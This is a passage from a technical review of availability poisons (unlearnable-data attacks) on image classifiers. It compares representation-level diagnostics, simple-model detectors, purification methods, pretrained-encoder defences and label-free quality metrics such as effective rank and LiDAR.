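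Even if the victims' classes are tighter, the tightness may be a by-product of the poisoning rather than the cause of the harm. The easiest way to make the generator's vectors agree within a class is probably to add a distinctive pattern to each class's images, and a linear model can read the labels from MI-UE's noise almost perfectly. Learning that pattern would lead a victim both to ignore the objects and to produce tight classes. Supervised contrastive training on clean images uses a very similar loss, and it yields tight classes and accurate classifiers. So the harm has to come from what the members of a class share in the encoder's vectors, which can't be determined from their degree of similarity alone.

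A direct test would keep the poisoned images unchanged and add a term to the victim's training loss that lowers within-class similarity. If high within-class similarity causes the damage, accuracy on clean images should recover. Styborski and colleagues' joint training gives some reason to doubt that it is the cause, since the method raised accuracy with almost no change in within-class similarity.

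Zhu and colleagues also tried to lower mutual information without using similarity. They took the recipes for two older poisons, added a small network that estimates mutual information, and adjusted the images to reduce its estimate. For error-minimising noise, measured information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. For adversarial poisons, information fell from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. In both cases accuracy fell with information, as predicted. But the strengthened error-minimising noise does less damage than the original adversarial poison, despite having lower information. The network also estimates only a lower bound on mutual information, so reducing its estimate doesn't guarantee that mutual information itself falls.

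MI-UE is designed for supervised training, so Zhu and colleagues had to add contrastive augmentation to it to attack SimCLR. This lowered accuracy from 91.71% to 52.84%. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 89.54%. Zhu and colleagues do not report mutual information or similarity for the contrastive encoders, for which theory gives the least reason to expect tightly clustered classes.

### Gradients with a clean baseline

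The gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues also compare poisons under one training method. As described earlier, they found that the gradients of clean images in the same class are more alike in poisoned networks than in a clean-trained one. The averages below come from their class-by-class figures, which show how completely this similarity separates the poisoned networks from the clean-trained one. The accuracies are for the same type of network with ordinary cropping and flipping.

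| Training data | Average gradient similarity | Range over the ten classes | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15 | 0.10–0.20 | 91.45% |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.32 | 0.27–0.41 | 24.82% |
| Neural tangent attack | 0.32 | 0.28–0.39 | 30.22% |
| Perturbation-induced linearization | 0.37 | 0.31–0.43 | 12.87% |
| Adversarial poison | 0.37 | 0.29–0.53 | 19.11% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 0.41 | 0.33–0.48 | 23.92% |
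| Self-ensemble protection | 0.43 | 0.29–0.60 | 8.94% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 0.44 | 0.32–0.57 | 23.24% |
| Autoregressive poison | 0.68 | 0.55–0.73 | 17.57% |

Perturbation-induced linearization is the authors' own poison, and self-ensemble protection is an adversarial poison made using several checkpoints from one training run. The highest value for any class after clean training is 0.199, and the lowest after poisoned training is 0.266, so a cut-off between them would classify all nine networks correctly.

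Among the poisoned networks, gradient similarity is a poor guide to severity. Its rank correlation with lost accuracy across the eight poisons is 0.52, close to the 0.57 for mutual information in the other study. Autoregressive poisons have by far the highest gradient similarity in this study and the lowest mutual information of the earlier poisons in the other, but neither study finds them the most damaging. Both measurements seem better for detecting that training went wrong than for estimating how much accuracy was lost.

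Shared mistakes on the clean images could explain the higher gradient similarity in the poisoned networks. A network trained on clean images but inaccurate for another reason, such as too few examples, might also have high gradient similarity. Without such a network as a control, it is unclear whether the cut-off separates poisoned networks from clean ones or only inaccurate networks from accurate ones.

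Liu and colleagues also measured clean-poison similarity in the gradients over the first ten epochs. For each batch, they computed the cosine similarity between the average gradient of the clean images and that of their poisoned copies. Before training, it was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight poisons. In the first epoch it was above 0.99 for five of them, but by the tenth it was between −0.09 and 0.01 for all eight. They conclude that the network soon stops learning anything from the poisoned images that would help with the clean ones.

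The similarity dropped at very different times for different poisons. With error-minimising noise it was already slightly negative in the first epoch, while with autoregressive poisons it was still 0.97 in the fourth and fell to 0.34 in the fifth. The early values near 1 probably do not mean that the network had learned the same things from both copies, because a network that still gives almost the same output for every image will produce nearly the same average gradient for any batch with the same labels.

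### Entangled features

If availability poisons do their damage by making classes tight and well separated, a poison that mixes the classes together should fail. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a poison, called entangled features. It targets adversarially trained networks, which most researchers thought were safe as long as the perturbation budget used in training was at least as large as the poison's.

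In the published code of Wen and colleagues, the poisoner first trains a reference network on clean images, making it robust to changes of up to 4 colour levels. The poisoner then computes each class's centroid, the average vector of its images, and changes each training image by up to 8 levels using one of two recipes. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes "push" as moving the image's vector away from the centroid of its own class, and "pull" as moving it towards the nearest centroid of another class. Both are roughly the reverse of MI-UE's aim.

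With poison and training budgets of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 13.31 points. This was seven times the drop from earlier poisons and equal to the effect of throwing away 83% of the training data. Zhu and colleagues later tested the same poison at several training budgets:

| Training | Clean images | Entangled features | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.45% | 91.96% | 9.95% |
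| Adversarial, 2 levels | 91.95% | 81.38% | 17.39% |
| Adversarial, 4 levels | 89.77% | 77.95% | 31.79% |
| Adversarial, 6 levels | 87.54% | 76.84% | 45.55% |
| Adversarial, 8 levels | 85.10% | 75.72% | 70.56% |

Entangled features lower accuracy by only 2.5 points under standard training, and the estimated mutual information stays nearly as high as on clean data. The tight-class account predicts this, so the poison is not a counterexample in that setting. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the poison lowers accuracy by 10 to 12 points at adversarial budgets of 2, 4 and 6 levels, although they describe it as ineffective at small budgets too.

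Adversarial training poses a problem for this account. At 8 levels, a poison that mixes classes does 9.4 points of damage, and one that tightens them does 14.5. If the victims' representations change as the poisoners intended, within-class similarity would fall under the first poison and rise under the second, so a diagnostic that looked only for unusually tight classes would miss the first. Nobody appears to have measured whether the representations change this way. As with MI-UE, "entangled" describes the vectors of the network used to make the poison. A victim that fits its poisoned training images well has to separate their classes, even if the reference network's vectors mixed them.

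The targeted version of Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons also moves images towards a wrong class, much like the pull recipe, but it does severe damage under standard training. One likely reason is the reference network used to make the poison. An ordinary network responds to faint features that mean nothing to people, and a poison built from them gives a standard-trained victim something consistent to learn. A robust network ignores many of those features, so a poison made with it has to alter the sturdier ones that an adversarially trained victim relies on. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that faint and sturdy features play distinct roles in poisoning standard and adversarial training, and show that a hybrid poison can harm both.

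## Tests of whether a model relies on the poison

The three statistics describe how an encoder arranges its vectors, and a researcher must infer from them what the network uses to make its decisions. For a more direct test, the researcher can change the poison pattern on an image and record whether the prediction changes, or replace the classifier and measure how much information about clean images the encoder's vectors still contain. An auditor who has only the downloaded data can run neither test, but can search the images for signs of poison.

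### Swapping the pattern

Kim and Sandoval-Segura trained ResNet-18 networks on four poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and then added the class patterns to clean test images. Each image received the pattern of its own class, the next class, or a random class. A network that relies only on the pattern should have an accuracy of 100%, 0% and 10%, respectively.

| Poison in training | Own class's pattern | Next class's pattern | Random class's pattern |
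|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 100% | 0% | 10.40% |
| Regions-4 (four coloured squares) | 99.99% | 0.25% | 10.42% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 86.33% | 0.86% | 12.41% |
| CUDA | 93.17% | 6.38% | 14.88% |

The first two networks behave almost exactly as predicted. The last column is a useful check on the one before it, which covers only one of the nine wrong classes. If a random draw gives the right pattern a tenth of the time, the one-pixel network must classify about 4% of images correctly under a wrong pattern, not the 0.86% measured with the next class alone. For CUDA, both figures are about 6%.

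*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports a test in which poison made for one image was added to a clean image of another class. Across seven poisons, the network predicted the poison's label at least 99.53% of the time and the image's label at most 0.18% of the time. The poison alone worked just as well. These results are much more extreme than the 48.97% that Wu and colleagues found in a similar test of error-minimising noise. The gap may arise because the two teams made their noise and trained their networks separately, but it means that a single swap test does not settle how far a type of poison controls a network.

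Swapping shows which cue the model follows when the pattern and the object indicate different classes. Even if the model follows the pattern, the encoder may still represent the object. Neither study included adversarial poisons. These can also fool a network trained on clean data, so a test of them would need such a network as a control.

Nobody appears to have measured clean-poison similarity on the same networks. It should fall when predictions follow the pattern, because the pattern must then move the vector across a decision boundary. But the fall can be small. When all the vectors share a large common part, the similarity can still be 0.99 after a move that changes the prediction, as in the earlier toy example.

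### Retraining only the last layer

To test whether useful features survive, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, 2023) saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of poisoned training. They froze each saved encoder, fitted a new linear layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on other clean images. This linear probe uses no poisoned data, so a low score has to come from the encoder. For comparison, an encoder with random weights scored 35.97%.

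The reported result for each poison comes from the best of the 60 saved encoders. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) ran the same kind of probe on fully trained networks, averaging over 70 networks for each dataset. Their clean-trained networks reached 86.51%.

| Poison | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, best epoch | Difference from random encoder | Dolatabadi and colleagues, end of training |
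|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 69.99% | +34.02 | 57.96% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% | +30.82 | – |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | +22.76 | 27.58% |
| Neural tangent attack | 57.12% | +21.15 | 31.00% |
| Regions-4 | 48.09% | +12.12 | – |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70% | +11.73 | – |
| Linearly separable patterns | 43.31% | +7.34 | 42.77% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 41.02% | +5.05 | 35.77% |
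| Error-minimising noise, per image | 39.56% | +3.59 | 33.05% |
| One-pixel shortcut plus error-minimising noise | 38.98% | +3.01 | – |
| Error-minimising noise, per class | 34.09% | −1.88 | – |

Error-minimising noise does the most lasting damage. With one pattern per class, even the best encoder did worse than a random one. The random baseline is about 40% in the 2023 paper's plots, and compared with that, the per-image version and the combination with one-pixel shortcuts did no better than random. For the first four poisons in the table, the best encoder had clearly learned something about objects.

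With autoregressive poisons and random noise, the useful features appeared in the first epochs and then faded. Choosing the best of 60 encoders by test accuracy therefore makes encoders trained on these poisons look better than they are at the end of training, when the autoregressive encoder scored below the random encoder from the other study. Zhu, Yu and Gao saw the same decline without replacing the classifier. Across four learning rates, a ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive poisons peaked at 65.70% accuracy on clean images, but it ended at 17.18% with the usual learning rate. The two probe studies disagree about the neural tangent attack, for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the features improved throughout training.

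The architecture matters too. A vision transformer kept useful features under all eleven poisons, scoring at least 7.5 points higher than a transformer with random weights. GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, did worse than a randomly weighted GoogLeNet on five of them.

A network can learn a shortcut and real features together, most clearly when it is trained on adversarial poisons. At the end of that training, the network's own classifier scored below chance, but a new last layer on the same encoder reached almost 70% accuracy. This fits the argument by Fowl and colleagues that a network trained on such poisons learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels, since a new layer only has to attach them to the right ones. Error-minimising noise leaves little in the encoder for a new layer to recover, but the usual accuracy test barely distinguishes the two failures.

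The probes agree poorly with the representation and gradient measurements described earlier. Across the five poisons that the studies share, the probes' end-of-training scores have a rank correlation of 0.30 with the mutual information that Zhu, Miao and colleagues estimated between clean and poisoned representations. Across six poisons, the correlation with the gradient similarity measured by Liu and colleagues is −0.12. Both correlations are new calculations from a handful of averages, and each team trained its own networks. Autoregressive poisons fit the expected pattern, with the lowest mutual information, the highest gradient similarity and the worst encoder, but adversarial poisons have the second-lowest mutual information estimate of the five and the best encoder. How strongly a poison moves an image's vector is a poor guide to how much information about the class remains in the clean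 image's vector.

### Loops among neurons

Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared whole networks. They recorded every neuron's activity over many inputs and treated two neurons as close if their activities were strongly correlated. They then linked all pairs within a certain distance and gradually raised that distance. Loops of linked neurons appear and later fill in as the distance grows, and a loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it lasts. They expected a shortcut to produce groups of neurons that are active together, which would make loops last longer.

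In ResNet-18, average persistence was 0.022 after clean training and between 0.028 and 0.044 after training on each of six poisons. The differences between groups of 70 networks were highly significant, but the values for individual networks overlapped. In DenseNet-121, persistence was below the clean value for four of the six poisons.

A second measure, the distance between a network's whole pattern of loops and that of a clean-trained network, was more consistent. For every poison and in both architectures, this distance was larger than the distance between two clean networks. It also tracked the damage to the encoder. Its rank correlation with probe accuracy was −0.77 for ResNet-18 and −0.99 for DenseNet-121. But like within-class similarity and effective rank, it needs a clean-trained network for reference.

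### Detecting poison without clean copies

Many poisons are easier to learn than objects, so an auditor who has only the downloaded dataset can check for them by training a simple model. Zhu, Yu and Gao train a linear model or a two-layer network on the suspect data and flag it if training accuracy exceeds 70%. Models this simple cannot fit ordinary photographs well, so high accuracy suggests an artificial cue.

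They support the method with a theorem about poisoned images, whereas the earlier work by Yu and colleagues tested the separability of the added noise alone. Suppose that an image has d colour values between 0 and 1, and that each class has a pattern that raises or lowers every value by ε at random. For N images in C classes, a linear classifier can label the whole poisoned set correctly with probability at least

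$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof uses the patterns as the classifier's weights, so the score for a class is the dot product of the image with that class's pattern. The right class gains dε² from its own pattern. The dot product of the original image with any pattern can interfere, as can the dot product of two different patterns, but both average zero. If the first stays within dε²/3 of zero and the second below dε²/4, the right class scores more than 8dε²/12 and every other class less than 7dε²/12. The two exponentials limit the chance that either condition fails.

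The theorem gives no useful guarantee for CIFAR-10. With 3,072 colour values and ε of 8/255, the first exponent is about −0.17, and multiplying the exponential term by NC (500,000) puts the limit far below zero. Images would need to be about 290 pixels square for the limit to be above zero. In the experiment, the classifier from the proof still labelled 49,963 of 50,000 poisoned images correctly.

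A second detector tests how well the label cue withstands a change in brightness. The auditor subtracts half the brightness range from every pixel, trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted images and tests it on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. The shift disrupts ordinary features, but most poison patterns survive it. The same 70% threshold applies.

| CIFAR-10 version | Linear model | Two-layer network | Brightness shift |
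|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% |
| Adversarial | 80.48% | 98.52% | 99.96% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% |
| CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% |

Zhu, Yu and Gao write that the two-layer network and the brightness shift each detect every poison, but in their own results neither simple model detects contrastive poisoning, and the brightness shift does not detect CUDA. An auditor should therefore run both kinds of detector.

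The linear model is the least dependable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' linear model reached only 62.40% accuracy on adversarially poisoned images and 31.48% on images from the neural tangent attack, for which Zhu, Yu and Gao report 97.39%. The right threshold also depends on the data. Zhu, Yu and Gao checked for false alarms on only three clean datasets, all of natural images. A linear model scores above 90% on clean handwritten digits, so the test would wrongly flag them as poisoned. The augmentation common in contrastive training can also hide the difference between clean and poisoned data. With this augmentation, the two-layer network scored 27.41% on clean data and 27.28% on data with error-minimising noise.

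Simple models work on many per-image poisons because the noises within a class resemble one another. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that the neural tangent attack's noises had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 within a class and 0.23 between classes. The averages were 0.12 and 0.002 for error-minimising noise, and 0.025 and 0.004 for adversarial poisons.

Autoregressive noise, by contrast, has a within-class similarity of 0.001. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear model reached 39.58% when fitted to the noise alone and 53.88% on clean images. The noises of a class share the rule that generates each pixel from its neighbours, and a small convolutional network can detect that rule. A trained ResNet-18 also followed the noise perfectly in the swap test. Pixel similarity between noises is therefore a poor substitute for similarity between the encoder's vectors, since an encoder can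 respond in the same way to noises that look unrelated.

### Finding the poisoned images in a mixed set

These detectors test a dataset as a whole. When 60% of the images were poisoned, the brightness test still flagged all five poisons that Zhu, Yu and Gao tried at that level, but at 40% it flagged two of them.

Iterative filtering aims to pick out individual poisoned images by how quickly a network learns them. The auditor trains a network briefly on the mixed set, marks as suspects the images the network already classifies correctly, and trains again with the suspects and the rest in separate groups. Each round gives a cleaner division, which guides the next. The difference in learning speed can be large. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that a ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise at a learning rate too low for it to fit clean CIFAR-10.

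The method will confuse poisoned images with easy clean ones, and it should work less well on a poison that takes longer to learn. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that a network trained on a partly poisoned set does about as well as one trained on only the clean part, so removing the poison improves accuracy little. For diagnosis, however, an auditor could use the images left after filtering to train the clean baseline that the similarity and rank statistics need.

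### Purified images as stand-ins for clean ones

An auditor might be able to remove the poison from each image and use the result in place of the missing original. This is a proposal, as no study appears to have computed clean-poison similarity this way. Tools for removing the poison exist, but their developers judge them by the accuracy of networks trained on the purified images.

The simplest tool is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Kim and Sandoval-Segura prefer to filter frequencies directly, because JPEG changes an image in several steps and it is hard to tell which one removed the poison. On CUDA images from CIFAR-10, keeping only low frequencies raised accuracy from 23.25% to 37.48%, random sharpening alone raised it to 29.01%, and combining the two raised it to 78.53%.

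Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fit a linear model to the poisoned images, then remove the directions it uses, one per class, from every image. Accuracy rose from 15.35% to 87.94% on one-pixel shortcuts, but stayed near 13% on autoregressive poisons, which have no such directions. With 100 classes the method removes too much, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 fell from 74.14% to 26.78%. Other methods use generative models. D-VAE separates the poison with an autoencoder, and AVATAR uses a diffusion model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that such methods need a lot of additional data.

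Incomplete purification would give false reassurance. In the toy model fitted to supervised training, removing the poison completely gives a clean-poison similarity of 0.70. If purification only halves the encoder's response to the pattern, the similarity between the poisoned and purified copies is 0.95. Purification can also cause a false alarm, because compression moves an image's vector even when there is no poison to remove. The auditor could estimate this effect by purifying images known to be clean, from any source, and measuring how far their vectors move in the same encoder.

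Swapping patterns between images may be more practical because it doesn't require clean copies, though this too is only a proposal. For linearly separable patterns and one-pixel shortcuts, the weights of the fitted linear model look almost the same as the original patterns. An auditor could add these recovered patterns to other images and record whether the suspect network predicts the class associated with each pattern.

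### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Nearly all the results so far come from networks that started with random weights. In practice, developers often take an encoder already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that most poisons are much weaker in this setting, even when fine-tuning can change every weight. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The pretrained network reached 84.10% when fine-tuned on clean data.

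| Poison | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable poison | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic poison | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained encoder already represents objects, so the planted pattern no longer has the same advantage early in training. On error-minimising noise, the pretrained network's weights moved about as far as they did on clean data, whereas the weights of a randomly initialised network soon stopped moving. Generating the older poisons with a pretrained network strengthened some more than others. Accuracy fell to 56.08% with robust error-minimising noise, 59.84% with error-minimising noise and 82.65% with the transferable poison.

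BAIT, the poison that Li, Xu and colleagues propose, builds the swap test into its design. In one step, a pretrained network learns to label images that carry their own class's pattern. In the next, the method adds a different class's pattern to each image and adjusts the pattern until the network predicts that class. It starts with the wrong classes that the network most easily confuses with the right one and ends with the least similar. The patterns can override what the encoder has already learned, and they also resist purification. JPEG compression at quality 20, which visibly degrades an image, raised accuracy only to 27.48%.

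BAIT is still effective only when nearly all the images are poisoned. When 90% were poisoned, accuracy was 71.88%, slightly above the 67.57% from training on the clean 10% alone.

Freezing the early layers protects the network further. Wang, Ni and colleagues froze two of the four blocks in a pretrained ResNet-18 at a time. With autoregressive poisons, accuracy was 79.27% when they froze the first two blocks and 12.41% when they froze the last two. They attribute this to the frequency content of natural images, which have most of their energy in broad, smooth variation. Early layers trained on such images respond weakly to finer variation, where poisons are relatively strong.

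Clean-poison similarity, measured at each layer, fell steadily with depth in a network trained from scratch on poison. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, it stayed above 0.98 in the first two stages. The comparison did not include a network trained from scratch on clean images, so it is unclear whether similarity stayed high because of pretraining or because the frozen layers never learned from the poison.

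Poison can remain in the representations even at a similarity of 0.98. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by a fifth of their length, and this difference can carry a consistent class signal that later layers can amplify. With the first two blocks frozen, the pretrained network reached 90.54% accuracy on clean data but only 64.93% on error-minimising noise and 45.76% on the robust version of that noise.

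## Effective rank across many unpoisoned encoders

Treating a high effective rank as reassuring, or a low one as a warning, assumes that high rank usually accompanies useful features and that healthy encoders rarely have low rank. Researchers have tested the link between rank and accuracy on hundreds of encoders trained on clean data, mostly to find a way to choose between encoders without labels.

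### Dimensional collapse and RankMe

Label-free training can fail without the loss revealing it. In complete collapse, the encoder gives every image the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ but lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than are available. Contrastive training prevents complete collapse, but Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that dimensional collapse still occurs. They attributed it to strong image alterations and to training's own tendency to favour low-rank solutions.

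*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates dimensional collapse at the projector's output but finds none at the encoder's output. Styborski and colleagues measured effective rank at the encoder's output, where there may be little collapse to detect.

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, the effective rank of the projector's output. They trained 110 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with five label-free methods: SimCLR, VICReg (which penalises outputs that are constant or correlated), a variant of each, and the clustering method DINO. Within each method they varied settings such as the learning rate and the weights of the loss terms, and they tested the encoders on 11 datasets. Encoders with a higher rank were generally more accurate than others trained with the same method. Choosing each setting by the highest rank gave ImageNet accuracy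 that was, on average, less than half a point lower than choosing it with labelled validation images. The encoders' ranks on ImageNet also had correlations above 0.99 with their ranks on other datasets.

### Why more dimensions might help

The reasoning behind RankMe starts from Cover's theorem, a 1965 result about how often a linear classifier can fit random labels. Take N points in general position in R dimensions and assign each to one of two classes by a coin flip. The probability that a plane through the origin separates the classes is

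$$P(N,R)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{R-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For 200 points in general position, a linear classifier with no bias term can fit about 0.2% of all two-class labellings in 80 dimensions, 50% in 100 and 99.8% in 120. Extra dimensions therefore make wrong labellings easier to fit as well as correct ones.

A second argument uses the matrix of correct labels, which has one row per image and a 1 in the column of the image's class. A linear probe on R-dimensional vectors produces matrices of rank at most R + 1. With 100 equally common classes and R = 16, the probe's squared error is therefore at least 83% of the sum of the label matrix's squared entries. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

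The argument connects matrix error to accuracy only loosely, since two dimensions were enough for the 100 classes around a circle in the earlier example. It also concerns ordinary rank rather than effective rank. An encoder with an effective rank of 16 can have an ordinary rank of 512 if most of its directions are weak, and a probe can amplify weak directions.

Both arguments are about training accuracy. Garrido and colleagues extended them to new images by checking that training and test accuracy rise together, as they do on clean data. Under an availability poison they no longer do, so the reasoning behind RankMe does not justify trusting a high rank measured on poisoned images.

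### Comparing supervised and contrastive encoders

Garrido and colleagues found that, even on clean data, some encoders reached full rank without correspondingly high accuracy. They call these degenerate solutions. On StanfordCars, a collection of car photographs, the VICReg encoder with the highest rank was not the most accurate. Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and advise comparing ranks only between training runs of the same method, because other factors also affect accuracy.

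The higher effective rank of contrastive encoders in the seven-poison comparison therefore doesn't show that their features are better. The supervised encoders' low rank doesn't show that their features are worse either, because the evidence that a high rank is necessary for good features comes only from label-free methods.

A larger study suggests that effective rank may relate to accuracy in opposite directions in models trained with and without labels. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) measured the encoder outputs of 260 vision models, including 32 trained without labels and 209 trained with them. The table gives the rank correlation between effective rank and the accuracy of a linear classifier, before and after dividing effective rank by the width of the output vector (its number of coordinates).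 Asterisks mark statistically significant values.

| Dataset | Label-free | Label-free, divided by width | Supervised | Supervised, divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.61* | 0.30* | −0.36* |
| ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.50* | 0.24* | −0.16 |
| Food-101 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.46* | −0.19 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −0.25 |
| Places-365 | 0.41* | 0.56* | 0.52* | −0.15 |
| EuroSAT | 0.62* | 0.00 | 0.48* | −0.59* |

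Wider networks tend to be larger and more accurate, and they can reach a higher effective rank, which could explain much of the positive correlation among supervised models. Dividing effective rank by width makes all six supervised correlations negative. That fits neural collapse, in which successful training reduces the number of dimensions the representations use. However, effective rank often grows more slowly than width, so the division may overcorrect and penalise wide models.

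The same problem affects comparisons within one family of networks. When Arputharaj and colleagues split the models into four architecture families, effective rank correlated positively and significantly with accuracy in 23 of 24 cases. After they divided effective rank by width, only one correlation remained significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. The encoders in the seven-poison comparison all have 512 coordinates, so differences in width cannot make effective rank informative there.

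The most consistent predictor in this study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the vectors lie. Lower values went with higher accuracy. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) reports the same for 33 label-free models, with rank correlations of about −0.8. This is compatible with a benefit from high effective rank, because a curved surface can extend in many directions. A helix, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spreads over three dimensions. Under poisoning, though, a low intrinsic dimension could also mislead, because it would also occur in an encoder that responds only to a few class patterns.

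### α-ReQ and LiDAR

Two other label-free measures are meant to correct for what effective rank misses. The first, α-ReQ (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022), measures how quickly the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix shrink. It assumes that the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i raised to the power −α, and estimates α by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on logarithmic scales. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found that encoders with α near 1 did best on new tasks. When α is 0, the eigenvalues are equal and effective rank is at its maximum, so under α-ReQ a very high rank counts as a fault, as does a very low one.

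Later tests did not support α-ReQ well. When Garrido and colleagues used it to choose VICReg's learning rate, a probe on the projector's output reached 36.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% when they used effective rank. They note that the assumed power law fits these outputs poorly. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the estimate of α depends on which eigenvalues one fits the line to. Among models with α below 1, accuracy on three datasets fell as α rose towards its supposed optimum.

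LiDAR, by Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, counts only directions that help to tell images apart. A researcher makes many altered views of each image, as in contrastive training, and computes two covariance matrices. Σ_b describes how the average vectors of different images vary, and Σ_w describes how the views of one image vary around their average. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

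$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}}=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

LiDAR is a variant of effective rank that gives a large weight to directions that differ between images but stay stable across views of the same image. For 32 VICReg encoders at the end of training, LiDAR had a rank correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, compared with 0.32 for ordinary effective rank at the encoder's output. Ordinary effective rank was therefore unreliable even among runs of one method. However, LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy for VICReg when Thilak and colleagues measured it at the wide output of the projector. LiDAR is also hard to compare between methods, because each method makes its views differently.

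### How noise and poison raise effective rank

The spectrum of a set of vectors can change without changing the information they contain. Thilak and colleagues point out that multiplying the vectors by a matrix can reshape the spectrum arbitrarily. If the matrix is invertible, a linear classifier can undo the change and make the same decisions. The change can still affect how easily a classifier learns from few examples. In *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) adjusted the spectra of trained encoders and found that the encoders then needed fewer labels.

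A small example shows how much noise can add to effective rank. Suppose that an encoder records ten uncorrelated object features, each with variance 1 and mean zero. Its effective rank is 10. Now add 90 uncorrelated directions with variance 0.1 each. The total variance is 19, so each object feature has a share of 1/19 and each new direction a share of 1/190. In the squared version,

$$\operatorname{erank}=\exp\left(\tfrac{10}{19}\log 19+\tfrac{9}{19}\log 190\right)\approx 57$$

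The unsquared version gives about 90. Neither calculation depends on what the new directions represent, so they could be random noise or the encoder's response to a poison that gives each image its own mixture of 90 patterns.

LiDAR can distinguish these two cases. The table applies when the noise changes with every view and the object features and poison patterns are equally stable across views.

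| What the vectors record | Effective rank | LiDAR | Object features available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten object features | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten object features and 90 directions of noise | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten object features and 90 directions of poison | 57 | 57 | 10 |
| 90 directions of poison | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The useless encoder in the last row scores highest on both measures. LiDAR ignores the noise, as Thilak and colleagues intended, but a poison that survives cropping and colour changes, as contrastive poisoning does, looks like a genuine image feature. A simpler poison can also produce a high rank. An encoder that detects only one pattern for each of 100 classes has an effective rank of 99 after the mean is subtracted, by the earlier calculation for neural collapse.

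The encoder in the last row would give every clean image the same vector, so running it on any set of clean images would expose it, even without the unpoisoned originals.

### Evidence from other kinds of model

Some recent work still treats effective rank as a sign of quality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it to compare encoders for microscope images of tissue at different magnifications, citing earlier reports that it correlates strongly with accuracy in that field. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) studies models that combine language with several image encoders. It finds a correlation of 0.89 between an encoder's effective rank and the model's score with that encoder alone, but with only five encoders, this correlation is barely statistically significant.

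The results are less favourable for medical scans. *Manekko* (Vaish, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared effective rank, divided by its maximum, across 12 encoders for three-dimensional scans. An encoder with random weights scored 0.52 on brain scans, the same as one trained with SimCLR. Across all 15 datasets, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of scans had one of the lowest values, 0.30, yet it was the most accurate of the standard label-free encoders at outlining organs and lesions. This evidence is limited because each rank estimate used only ten scans and one vector per scan, whereas the outlining relied on vectors for small regions.

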